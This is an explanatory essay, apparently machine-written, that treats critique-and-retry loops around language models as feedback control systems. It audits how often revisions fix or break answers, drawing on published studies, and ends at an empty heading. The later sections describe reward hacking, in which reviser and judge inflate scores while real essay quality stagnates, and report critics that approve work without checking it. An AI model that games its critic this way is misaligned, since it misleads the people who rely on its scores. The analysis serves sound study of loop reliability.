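# Critique-and-retry loops around language models: stability, failure modes and lessons from control theory

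## How a critique-and-retry loop works as a control system

A critique-and-retry loop is an automatic procedure for improving a language model's output. The model, called the reviser, writes a first version. A critic, which can be a model, a test suite or a person, judges it, and the reviser then revises it in response. One critique and the revision that follows make a round. Rounds repeat until the output passes a check or a budget of time, money or attempts runs out.

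Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that measure and correct their own output. Engineers have known since the nineteenth century that these systems can settle, swing back and forth or get steadily worse, and for many machines they can calculate in advance which will happen. It is less clear how much of that calculation applies when the output is text.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a loop used at OpenAI, where a small team built a software product entirely from code written by the company's coding agent, Codex. An engineer describes a task in a prompt. Codex writes a patch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the patch into the shared code. It then reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and responds to their comments, repeating the process until all the agent reviewers approve. Humans may review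 the result but don't have to. Over five months the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and single runs often lasted more than six hours. These figures measure throughput, and Lopopolo does not compare patches before and after review, so we can't tell from this case how much the reviewing adds.

### Where the criticism comes from

The critic in such a loop can be the same model as the reviser, a second model, a person, or an external check, and one loop can use all four. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on a language model's judgment, such as running the code or checking a proof. When Codex reviews its own patch, the critic and the reviser are the same model. The extra agent reviewers may or may not run on a different model, and a failed build comes from an external check.

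Two loops can share a goal but have different kinds of critic, so it takes some care to tell which kind a loop has. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes the /goal command. The user types a condition, such as that all tests in a certain folder pass. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far, judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible, and gives a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the working model uses the reason as guidance for its next turn. The critic in this loop is a second model that cannot run commands or open files, so it sees a test result only if the working model has run the tests and the result appears in the conversation. A user who wants an external check to be the critic can instead install a Stop hook, a script that can run the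 tests each time the agent finishes a turn.

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, sorts loops more finely, into five levels according to what checks the output: a deterministic test, a rule such as a style checker, slow evidence from the field, a model acting as judge, or a human. Macedo classified by hand the fifty designs in a public catalogue of loops. Half relied mainly on the first level and a fifth on the second. Eleven relied on a model judge and one on a human. However, these designs all come from a single catalogue, and people who publish their designs probably take more care over the check than people who only run loops.

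In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received a review from an AI. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 cases and a different one in 45,269 (some pull requests had both). The number of AI-reviewed pull requests rose from under a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. The same product may use different models, and humans may also have reviewed these pull requests. The study calls the arrangement "closed-loop" because AIs both write and review the code. In control engineering, the loop is closed only if the review changes the next version, and the counts do not show how often that happened.

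### From Self-Refine to loop engineering

Two papers from March 2023 gave the technique its usual form. In one of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, wrote feedback on it, and then rewrote the answer with the feedback and all earlier attempts in its prompt, for at most four rounds. The gains were uneven across the seven tasks tested. GPT-4's score rose from 15.0 to 45.0 on writing sentences that had to contain a long list of given words and from 27.3 to 36.0 on speeding up code, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 on school mathematics. Madaan and colleagues attributed the poor result in mathematics to the critic, noting that another model, ChatGPT, had judged that everything looked good in 94% of cases. The gain in mathematics grew to more than five points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

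*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the loop among three components. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short lesson from the failure. The lesson is added to a memory of one to three entries that the actor uses on its next attempt. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own unit tests, small programs that check one behaviour each, and the loop ran them. Accuracy on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%.

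The same paper's less famous results matter more here. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the loop lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the drop to the model's own tests. Programs that passed them were still wrong 16% of the time, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. On fifty hard problems in Rust, the plain model solved 60%, the full loop 68%, and the loop without tests 52%. Without tests, the agent had no way to check whether a program was correct, so it kept editing and broke programs that had been right.

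These were 2023 models, and the loops have since moved from research prompts into products. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) traces this change. Claude Code gained a command for recurring runs in March 2026, Codex gained goals with machine-checkable completion conditions in April, and /goal followed in May. In June, developers began to call the design of such loops "loop engineering". Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of a one-line instruction that makes Claude Code return to a pull request every five minutes, address the review comments and fix any failed checks.

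Lulla and colleagues then searched 36,487 software repositories and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217 of them, or 0.59%. Most of these loops automatically reviewed pull requests. Loops that developers start from their own machines leave no trace in a repository, so the true share is probably higher. Lulla and colleagues also collected practitioners' accounts, in which some loops kept "fixing" without end and some critics approved work without checking it. They found no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits.

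*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 112 long programming tasks, with and without an outer loop that sent the agent back to unfinished work. The best combination, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 19 tasks without the outer loop and 28 with it. Agents under every loop design also broke things that had worked earlier in the run. A control engineer would want to know how the gain in completed tasks compares with that damage.

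### Feedback control, starting from a thermostat

A thermostat holds a room at a chosen temperature, called the setpoint, say 20 °C. The room is the plant, control theory's word for the thing being controlled, and a thermometer is the sensor. The error signal is the difference between the setpoint and the thermometer's reading, so at 17 °C it is three degrees. The controller is the rule that turns the error signal into an instruction. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois use the term control law for this rule. The heater is the actuator, the device that carries out the instruction.

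The room's behavior also depends on gain and delay. Gain is the size of the correction for a given error. A heater that delivers two kilowatts per degree of error has twice the gain of one that delivers one kilowatt per degree. Delay is the time between an action and a change in the measurement. A radiator takes minutes to warm the air around the thermometer and stays hot after the heater stops, so a high-gain heater can push the room well past 20 °C before the thermometer registers the change.

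A heater on a timer, by contrast, is open-loop: it gives off the same heat whether the room is freezing or stifling. Closing the loop helps because nobody then needs a good description of the room. If somebody opens a window, the temperature falls, the error grows and the heating increases. Feedback is attractive for language models for the same reason, since nobody can describe them well enough to get the output right by design at the first attempt. Macedo's test of whether a loop is really closed is whether the result of one turn changes the next action. If it doesn't, the "loop" is a scheduled prompt.

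A feedback loop corrects only the error that its sensor measures. A thermometer mounted above the radiator will read 20 °C while the far side of the room stays cold, and a better heater will not help.

The parts carry over to a language-model loop roughly as follows.

| Part | In the heated room | In the language-model loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The reviser with its task and tools |
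| Setpoint | 20 °C | The condition the work must meet, such as a specification |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The critic |
| Error signal | Degrees below target | Failed tests, review comments, a score below target |
| Controller | The thermostat's rule | The rule that turns a verdict into the next step |
| Actuator | Heater | The prompt that carries the criticism to the reviser |
| Gain | Heat per degree of error | Amount of rewriting per unit of criticism |
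| Delay | Minutes before the air warms | Changes to the work between the version judged and the version revised |

The controller is the part designers most easily overlook, because in a simple script it only tries again. But it can have far more options than a thermostat does. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists what it could do after a failed test: revise the code, inspect something the code depends on, call another tool, go back to an earlier state, ask for help, or stop.

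The sensor in a critique-and-retry loop can mislead, like the thermometer above the radiator. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) separates measured error from true error in a benchmark for programs that run on small devices. The agent works from a written brief, tests its program with the tools it can see, and decides when to submit. A hidden evaluator judges how the device behaves only after the agent submits. The visible tests supply the measured error and the hidden evaluator stands in for the true error, so an agent that stops once the visible tests pass can still be far from the setpoint.

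The table shows one possible mapping. In Self-Refine, a single model is the sensor and also part of the plant. Liu and Meng treat one model as both controller and plant, and CyberCorrect has its own mapping. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) applies the vocabulary to training from human feedback, with the model as the system, human feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. That loop changes the model, while a critique-and-retry loop changes only the text the model is given. Since the labels fit so many arrangements, a good fit proves little. The vocabulary is useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

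### The simplest loop, worked by hand

Suppose a document must be 1,000 words long and the first draft has 900. A word counter is the critic. Write r for the setpoint, y for the current length and e = r − y for the error, which starts at 100. In each round the reviser adds k times the reported error, where k is the gain, and a negative error means cutting. The new length is y + ke, so the new error is

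r − (y + ke) = e − ke = (1 − k)e.

Every round multiplies the error by the same factor, and after n rounds the error is (1 − k)ⁿ times what it was at the start. Five rounds at three different gains give these errors, in words:

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | −50 | −150 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | 12.5 | −12.5 | −337.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 506.3 |
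| 5 | 3.1 | −3.1 | −759.4 |

At k = 0.5, the reviser fixes half of the shortfall each time, and the document gradually approaches the target length. At k = 1.5, it overcorrects every time, so the draft is alternately too long and too short, but each error is half the size of the last. At k = 2.5, each correction leaves a larger error than the one before. The document has 1,759 words by the fifth round, and the sixth would require a length of minus 139 words, which is impossible.

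The error shrinks steadily for k between 0 and 1, alternates in sign but still shrinks for k between 1 and 2, and grows for k above 2. At exactly 1, a single round removes the error, and at exactly 2, the draft alternates between 900 and 1,100 words indefinitely. The columns for 0.5 and 1.5 show errors of the same size in every row, so someone who logged only how far off each draft was could not tell the cautious loop from the overshooting one.

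Delay narrows the range of gains for which the loop is stable. Suppose the critic is one version behind, so the word count always refers to the previous draft. The new error is then the current error minus k times the one before it. With k = 1.5 and an error of 100 on both of the first two drafts, the next five errors are −50, −200, −125, 175 and 362.5, so a gain that converged with fresh measurements now makes the errors grow. The upper limit on k has dropped from 2 to 1. (Solutions grow or shrink like powers of the roots of z² − z + k = 0, and for k above ¼ both roots have size √k.) Anthropic seems to have designed /goal with a related problem in mind. Claude Code skips the evaluation while background work is still running, and evaluates only after a turn that ends with none.

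### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The word-count example works because the error is a number, the setpoint is known, the plant stays the same from round to round, and the same criticism always produces the same revision. Most writing and programming tasks do not obviously meet these four conditions, and later sections test each one against experiments.

Some loops do have a numerical error. The OpenAI team asks Codex to make a service start in under 800 milliseconds, and Anthropic's guide gives the example of raising a web page's quality score to 90. But a review comment such as "this function is hard to follow" has no numerical size. Even a count of failing tests differs from a temperature because it cannot go below zero. A reviser that overcorrects will instead break something that used to pass, which is the damage Li and colleagues observed.

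The setpoint is often a proxy for what somebody wants. Lulla and colleagues quote a practitioner who warns that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", which may differ from the goal behind it. Loops can still help when quality is partly a matter of taste. Madaan and colleagues used them on dialogue and found that people preferred the revised replies, although the only signal was a model's opinion. Macedo's claim that no loop is possible for matters of pure taste, because there is no reproducible check to stop on, therefore seems too strong as a general rule. However, there is no reliable way to tell when such a loop has reached its goal.

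The plant also changes between rounds, because in Self-Refine the prompt grows with every draft and every piece of feedback. Scores on the long-word-list task give a rough measure of progress. Averaged over three models, they were 29.0 before any revision and 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after successive rounds. If 100 is the setpoint, the first round removed 16% of the remaining gap, the second 11% and the third 6%, so no single value of k fits the series. The reviser may be getting worse at using feedback, or it may be fixing the easy omissions first and leaving the harder ones. These explanations call for different remedies, and the averages are not enough to distinguish them.

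Language models don't respond to criticism in a fully repeatable way, because they usually pick their words partly at random. The same criticism can lead to a light edit one time and a rewrite the next. Suppose k is either 0.5 or 2.5 in each round, with equal probability, so that each round either halves the error or makes it 1.5 times as large. One round of each leaves the error at three quarters of its former size, so a typical run slowly improves. But the average error size over many runs does not fall, because the error in a few runs grows fast enough to cancel the progress of the rest.

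## Measuring whether another round helps

Few outputs have an error as simple as a missing hundred words, but people and programs can score many of them as right or wrong. We can then track a batch of tasks instead of a single document, and ask whether more of the outputs will be right after another round.

Comparing accuracy before and after a round shows whether the round helped on that batch, but not how many answers it fixed and how many it broke. A round that fixes 5 answers and breaks none raises the total as much as one that fixes 50 and breaks 45. A designer who knows about the 45 broken answers can try to protect them, which would add far more correct answers than the round's net gain of 5.

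### The paired audit

The remedy is to score each task twice, before and after the round, and keep the pairs. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls this a paired audit and gives an example with 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2, an open model, first solved the problems alone. It then solved them again with a worked solution by another open model, Mistral, in its prompt. Every problem falls into one of four cells:

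| | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 305 | 114 | 419 |
| Wrong at first | 32 | 49 | 81 |
| Total | 337 | 163 | 500 |

The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that the round made right, here 32 of 81, or 0.395. The corruption rate, γ (gamma), is the share of right answers that it made wrong, here 114 of 419, or 0.272. Accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674, even though the round fixed about 40% of the errors.

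Reitich then swapped the models, so that Mistral solved the problems with Llama's solutions in its prompt. The round corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and made only 10 of 173 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 0.346 to 0.852. So c and γ describe a model only on a particular set of tasks, with a particular prompt and scoring rule, and they have to be measured again if any of these changes.

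Both scores must also measure the same thing. If the score before the round records whether the answer is correct, and the score after it records whether a judge approved it, the table measures the judge's mistakes rather than the effect of revising.

An audit is most useful for comparing methods that start from the same answers. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three ways of checking mathematical solutions on 1,190 shared first answers, of which 543 were right. The three methods made nearly the same number of right answers wrong (20, 23 and 22) but corrected 61, 79 and 261 wrong ones. The third method therefore did best because it corrected more errors, and making the other two more cautious about changing answers would have helped them little.

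### From two rates to a forecast

Write p for the share of answers that are correct before the round. The round gains a fraction c of the wrong share, 1 − p, and loses a fraction γ of the correct share, p, so accuracy changes by

(1 − p)c − pγ.

For Llama 3.2, the gain was 0.162 × 0.395 = 0.064 and the loss was 0.838 × 0.272 = 0.228. The difference, −0.164, is the fall from 0.838 to 0.674. The calculation so far is only arithmetic, so it holds for any completed audit.

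The round helps if (1 − p)c is larger than pγ. Multiplying out gives c > p(c + γ), so the condition is

p < c/(c + γ).

Call the right-hand side p\*. A round raises an accuracy below p\* and lowers one above it.

Going beyond one round takes an assumption, namely that c and γ stay the same. The accuracy after a round is p + (1 − p)c − pγ, which rearranges to c + (1 − c − γ)p. An accuracy of exactly p\* does not change, so p\* = c + (1 − c − γ)p\*. Subtracting one from the other gives

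new accuracy − p\* = (1 − c − γ)(p − p\*).

Every round multiplies the distance from the break-even point p\* by the same factor, so repeated rounds tend toward p\* wherever they start.

The word-count example had the same form, with the gain k in place of c + γ, and its error grew without limit once k passed 2. Here c and γ are shares that cannot exceed 1, so their sum cannot exceed 2 and the distance from p\* cannot grow. The process fails to settle only if both rates are 0, when nothing ever changes, or both are 1, when every answer flips in every round. In all other cases, the sum determines how quickly the distance shrinks. At c + γ = 0.9, one round removes nine tenths of the distance, while at 0.1 it takes about seven rounds to remove half.

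If c + γ is more than 1, the factor is negative and accuracy jumps from one side of p\* to the other each round. This is easiest to see with yes/no questions, where changing an answer always turns a wrong one right or a right one wrong. Suppose a model changes 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones when asked to reconsider. Then c and γ are both 0.8, p\* is 0.5, and an accuracy of 90% goes to 26%, then 64%, then 41% over the next three rounds.

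*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reports a similar result for models that reviewed their own answers without outside information. With one prompt, Llama-2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge went from 64% to 24% and then to 43%. Constant rates of c = 0.54 and γ = 0.93 would reproduce these figures, but this is weak evidence that the rates were constant, because two free parameters can fit most pairs of changes, though not all. GPT-4-Turbo's scores on school mathematics, 91.5%, 88% and 90%, would need a correction rate of 1.4, which is impossible. Its rates may have changed between rounds, but the rebound is only four answers out of 200 and could be chance.

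### A loop can settle below where it began

A control engineer calls a loop stable if its output settles after a disturbance. By that standard, nearly every loop with constant rates is stable, but its usefulness depends on whether it starts above or below p\*.

In the example of Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solutions, p\* is 0.592 and the factor is 0.333, so each round would leave a third of the distance. Starting from 0.838, the forecast is:

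| Round | Accuracy | |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.838 | measured |
| 1 | 0.674 | measured |
| 2 | 0.619 | hypothetical |
| 3 | 0.601 | hypothetical |
| 4 | 0.595 | hypothetical |
| 5 | 0.593 | hypothetical |

The curve flattens nicely, at a level 25 points below the start. (The later rows describe an imaginary loop that keeps these rates. Llama 3.2 did not see its own earlier answer and chose its words without randomness, so literally repeating the call with the same Mistral solution would give the same answers again.)

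Real loops can also level off at an accuracy below that of their first drafts. *ExeCRE* (2026) tracks several code-repair methods over repeated rounds. One of them, ConTested, often flagged correct programs as faulty, and its accuracy stayed nearly flat, below that of the first drafts. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell and then levelled off when they asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" after each answer to a school mathematics problem. In both cases, a designer who stopped the loop when the scores stopped moving would have ended up with worse results than the first drafts.

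### Why stronger models can afford less corruption

For another round to help, c/γ must exceed p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio rises steeply as models become more accurate. The table gives the highest corruption rate at which a round still breaks even, for correction rates of 35% and 100%.

| Accuracy before the round | c must exceed γ by a factor of | Highest γ if c = 35% | Highest γ if c = 100% |
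|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 35% | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.35% | 1.0% |

Another round of revision can lower a strong model's accuracy because most of its answers are already right. At 95% accuracy, even a reviser that fixed every error would make the results worse overall if it broke more than one in nineteen of the right answers.

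Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, audited 29 open models that revised their answers without outside help. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19% of its right ones. On yes/no questions about short passages, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers but broke only 5.4% of its right ones. The large model had the better loop as measured by the break-even point p\*, which was 87% for the large model and 65% for the small one. But the large model started at 89% accuracy, above its break-even point, and lost 1.1 points, while the small model started at 17% and gained 25.5.

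Across all of Zhang's tests, revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes/no questions, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

In the best-known negative result in this field, from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first and 183 after one round of reviewing its own work. Reitich points out that little can be inferred from these totals. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the round fixed between zero and nine of them and broke between eight and seventeen correct ones, which means the correction rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

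The second round lowers the total to 178. If both rounds had the same rates, c would be about 0.32 and γ about 0.057, so the first round would have fixed roughly three answers and broken eleven, and p\* would be near 85%. These estimates are guesses, because they assume constant rates and GPT-4's outputs were sampled partly at random, but they show that a reviser could fix a third of its errors and still produce this decline.

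Huang and colleagues also ran a version with an oracle, which used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. Accuracy rose to 195 of 200. Reitich notes that the gain must have come from exactly four corrections, since no right answer could change. The oracle is of no practical use because it requires the answer key, but the comparison shows that GPT-4 could correct some of its errors and that it lost accuracy without the oracle because it also changed correct answers.

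Strong models' remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek, which got 94% right, corrected 5 of its 30 errors when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5, which got 66% right, corrected 45 of its 168. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Most of DeepSeek's were misreadings of the problem or faulty logic, while most of GPT-3.5's were arithmetic slips. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and each model classified its own errors. Li tested only wrong answers, so we don't know how many right answers the same prompt would have made wrong.

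### Is there a safe level of corruption?

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) derives the same break-even condition for repeated self-revision. It tests seven newer models on two datasets of mathematics problems and one of multi-step reasoning questions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and did not change for o4-mini. It fell for the other four models, including GPT-5. The corruption rate was below about 0.5% for the first three models and above that for the other four.

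A boundary near 0.5% is what one would expect from accurate models that rarely correct their mistakes. At 95% accuracy, for example, a model that corrects a tenth of its errors breaks even at a corruption rate of 0.53%. The formula contains no fixed cutoff, however, and models that start with lower accuracy can tolerate much more corruption. The best method in *BiVerify* broke 4.1% of right answers and still raised accuracy by 20 points from a baseline of 46%. The test should therefore use the ratio of c to γ, because a fixed cutoff for γ is at best a shortcut for strong models.

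Liu and Meng call their condition a stability threshold. "Break-even threshold" would be a clearer name, since a loop that fails the condition still settles.

The paper's most useful experiment changes the prompt. A "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising, lowered GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Models that already had very low corruption hardly changed, as the formula predicts. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, the same paper under its earlier title, defines the rates per round, so the damage accumulates and a 2% rate can produce a 6.2-point loss.

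Once the prompt had eliminated corruption, every correction raised accuracy, so the final gain of 0.2 points means that GPT-4o-mini corrected almost nothing. The prompt made the loop harmless, but the gain was too small to make it worth running. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that a prompt can suppress corruption, but that raising the correction rate probably takes training. They also tried an adaptive rule that halted harmful revision, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

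### How well one round predicts five

If the rates are constant, a single audited round is enough to forecast all later ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring c and γ in one round and comparing the predicted curve with five actual rounds. They used eight models and eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reading, but did not test every model on every dataset. The predicted and measured curves lie close together in the published graphs. However, they give no figure for the typical error, so it is hard to say whether a five-round forecast is usually off by one point or by several.

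A second test is more convincing. The formula implies that starting accuracy does not affect final accuracy. Yang and colleagues planted right and wrong first answers so that Llama3-8B began at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and accuracy moved to the same final level each time. When they supplied an oracle, which makes γ zero and p\* equal to 1, accuracy climbed toward 100%. They suggest choosing among prompts by comparing p\*, which takes only one round per prompt. They call p\* an upper bound, but accuracy that starts above it, as in the "Are you sure?" case, falls to it.

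The setup favored constant rates because the model saw only the question and its latest answer in each round. Self-Refine and Reflexion add earlier attempts, or lessons from them, to the prompt. The prompt in round four therefore contains material that was not there in round one, so there is less reason to expect the same rates.

### When the rates drift

Rates can also drift even if the reviser stays the same, because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose a batch has 100 wrong answers. Each round has an 80% chance of fixing any given error among 50 of them, and no chance of fixing the other 50. For simplicity, assume the reviser never makes a right answer wrong.

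| Round | Wrong before | Corrected | c for that round | Wrong afterwards | Forecast from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 0.13 | 52 | 36 |
| 3 | 52 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 50.4 | 21.6 |

The chance of fixing any particular answer stays the same across rounds, but c falls from 0.40 to 0.03 because the easy errors tend to be fixed first. A forecast based on round one would overestimate the number of further corrections by about 29. Similarly, fragile correct answers tend to break early, which would make γ fall too. Other effects can raise γ. For example, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that models get worse at recognizing correct answers that stay in the loop.

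Shrinking gains alone do not prove that c is falling. *KOR-Bench* (2024), a set of reasoning puzzles, allowed models up to five rounds and found most of the improvement in the first two. But gains also shrink when c stays constant, because fewer errors remain to be fixed. With 100 wrong answers and a constant c of 0.40, the first three rounds fix 40, 24 and 14.4 answers. Distinguishing the two cases requires recomputing c in every round from the answers that are still wrong.

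DeepSeek's results in Li's experiment do seem to show a falling correction rate. Over three rounds of checking and solving again, it corrected 6 of its 30 errors, essentially all in the first round. At a constant 20% per round, it would have corrected about 15. One possible explanation is that the remaining errors were deep. Another is that DeepSeek ran without randomness, and a model given much the same prompt again is likely to repeat its answer.

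The mix of tasks matters for the same reason as the mix of errors. Reitich measured the rates on two samples of arithmetic problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third, with Mistral receiving Llama's solutions. When the samples had the same mix of simple and complex problems, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points. When Reitich reweighted the third sample so that all problems had the same complexity, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level of complexity cut it to 3.8 points. A team that measures c and γ on a public benchmark and then runs the loop on its own, harder work should expect larger prediction errors, as in the reweighted sample.

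Supplied context can change the rates even more. In a test with Python problems from the MBPP set, Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests. It broke 28. With the same instructions plus a piece of helper material written by Mistral, it broke 100. The test covered only programs that already passed, so the helper may have made up for the extra breakages by repairing failed programs. Llama 3.2 had written 960 programs, so 603 had failed, and the helper would have to bring about 72 extra corrections among those to offset the 72 extra breakages.

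The order of the candidate answers also matters. In another of Reitich's experiments, a judging model picked one of four candidate answers to each of 200 problems, with Llama 3.2's original answer listed first. Shuffling the candidates raised c from 0.26 to 0.35 and γ from 0.02 to 0.08. Accuracy changed little, from 79.5% to 77%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed that the judge had largely been keeping whichever answer came first.

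A designer who chains different kinds of rounds and multiplies their rates together also assumes that the next step affects all right answers the same way, however they came to be right. Reitich checked this with a two-step chain, in which Mistral revised its answers with Llama's help and a third model then verified and fixed them. On average the chained rates came close to those measured directly across both steps, but in one group of problems a rate was off by 13 points. There is more reason to audit a chain from end to end as it gets longer.

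### What can spoil an audit

Some apparent corrections have nothing to do with reasoning. A scoring program usually has to extract the final answer from a page of text, and it counts an answer it can't find as wrong. If the model runs out of space on its first try and finishes on its second, the audit records a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied this in 29 combinations of model and task. Prompts under which revisions often ran out of space made revising look harmful. With repaired prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first attempts, and revising looked helpful. In the 12 combinations with a substantial share of unreadable answers, changes in readability outweighed changes in the answers themselves.

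Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, where the apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from cases where both answers were readable. The fix is to give the audit a third status besides right and wrong, "unreadable", and to compute c and γ only from pairs in which the program could read both answers. This correction is imperfect because revising affects which pairs qualify. In the most dramatic case above, part of Zhang's 25.5-point gain may also come from making unreadable answers readable, since Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong and 17% is far below what Llama-3.1-8B normally scores on GSM8K.

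Small samples cause a different problem, which gets worse as models improve. To show with 95% confidence that a loop's corruption rate is below 0.5%, a designer needs about 600 right answers, even if the loop breaks none of them. Measuring the correction rate requires wrong answers, and a model with 95% accuracy produces only about a hundred of those in 2,000 tasks. Many published tests of strong models, including Huang and colleagues' 200-problem test of GPT-4, are too small to estimate either rate precisely.

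Finally, a round can raise accuracy and still be a poor use of model calls. Huang and colleagues repeated the Self-Refine task of writing sentences with a long list of required words, but moved the requirements from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. A single call then scored 81.8, and adding the self-correction rounds lowered the score to 75.1. They also compared debate, in which copies of a model criticize each other's answers, with a majority vote over independent answers. On GSM8K, one call scored 76.7%, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, and a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

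## Choosing and checking the critic

The audits in the last section scored every answer against an answer key. A loop at work has only its critic to go by.

### What a biased sensor does to a loop

In the word-count example, suppose the counter includes 50 words of headings that should not count. Write b for this bias, so the counter reads y + b. Each round now gives

new y = y + k(r − y − b),

and the length stops changing only when r − y − b = 0, which means y = r − b.

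If the loop settles, it settles at 950 words, which the counter reads as 1,000. Changing the gain k would not correct this error, because the final length does not depend on k. Running more rounds would not correct it either.

A constant bias is easy to correct. Somebody counts one draft by hand, finds the 50 extra words and raises the setpoint to 1,050. But a language model's bias depends on the text it judges, and the reviser writes that text. Suppose a reviser can make ten changes that each add a point of real quality, and any number of cosmetic changes that each lower quality by a tenth of a point. The critic adds a point to its score for either kind. The reviser makes one change of each kind per round until the real ones run out, then continues with one cosmetic change per round. After ten rounds, the score is up 20 points and quality is up 9. After thirty, the score is up 40 and quality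 is up only 7. The bias has grown from nothing to 33 points, so a correction worked out at the start would be useless by the end.

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a score rises while what it should measure stagnates or falls. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in models trained against a learned score, where true quality peaks and then declines.

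### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward hacking also occurs without training. They used 23 personal essays written by people for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored an essay and commented on it, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. Five rounds gave six versions of each essay, counting the original. The judge and author had the same rubric, with scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and an overall score. Each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 runs per model for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

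Every version also got scores from outside the loop. An "offline" judge used the same model and rubric, but it saw one essay at a time, without the earlier dialogue, and the author did not see its scores. Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays. Three of them graded each essay, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Since both judges were the same model, a general bias toward machine-written prose cannot explain the gap. Human and model scores for conventions rose together through all the rounds, so the loop did improve the grammar. Human scores on the other items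 levelled off after one round or later declined.

The gap was clear when the two copies, author and judge, saw the same number of earlier rounds, even if they saw only one. It was not statistically significant when one copy saw one round and the other saw three, although the second copy then had more text than either had in the one-round setting. Sharing context therefore mattered more than its length, though when context was shared, three rounds produced a wider gap than one. Pan and colleagues suggest that as the shared dialogue grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles make up less of the prompt, and both copies settle on the same misreading of the rubric.

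Giving the critic a different history from the reviser's, or none, is an easy precaution. The evidence for it is modest, because the experiment used only 23 essays, and a real gap can fail to reach significance in a sample that small. The same model also always played both roles, so the experiment did not test whether a different model would have been a better critic.

GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores were rising by the later rounds. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are not enough to show a trend.

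One run that the paper prints in full also shows how noisy such a judge can be. The first revision kept every event in the story and mostly changed the wording, but the details score rose from 5 to 8. Later the author returned an essay unchanged. The judge repeated its previous praise word for word, added a request for more detail, and lowered the details score from 9 to 7.

### The same gap in newer loops

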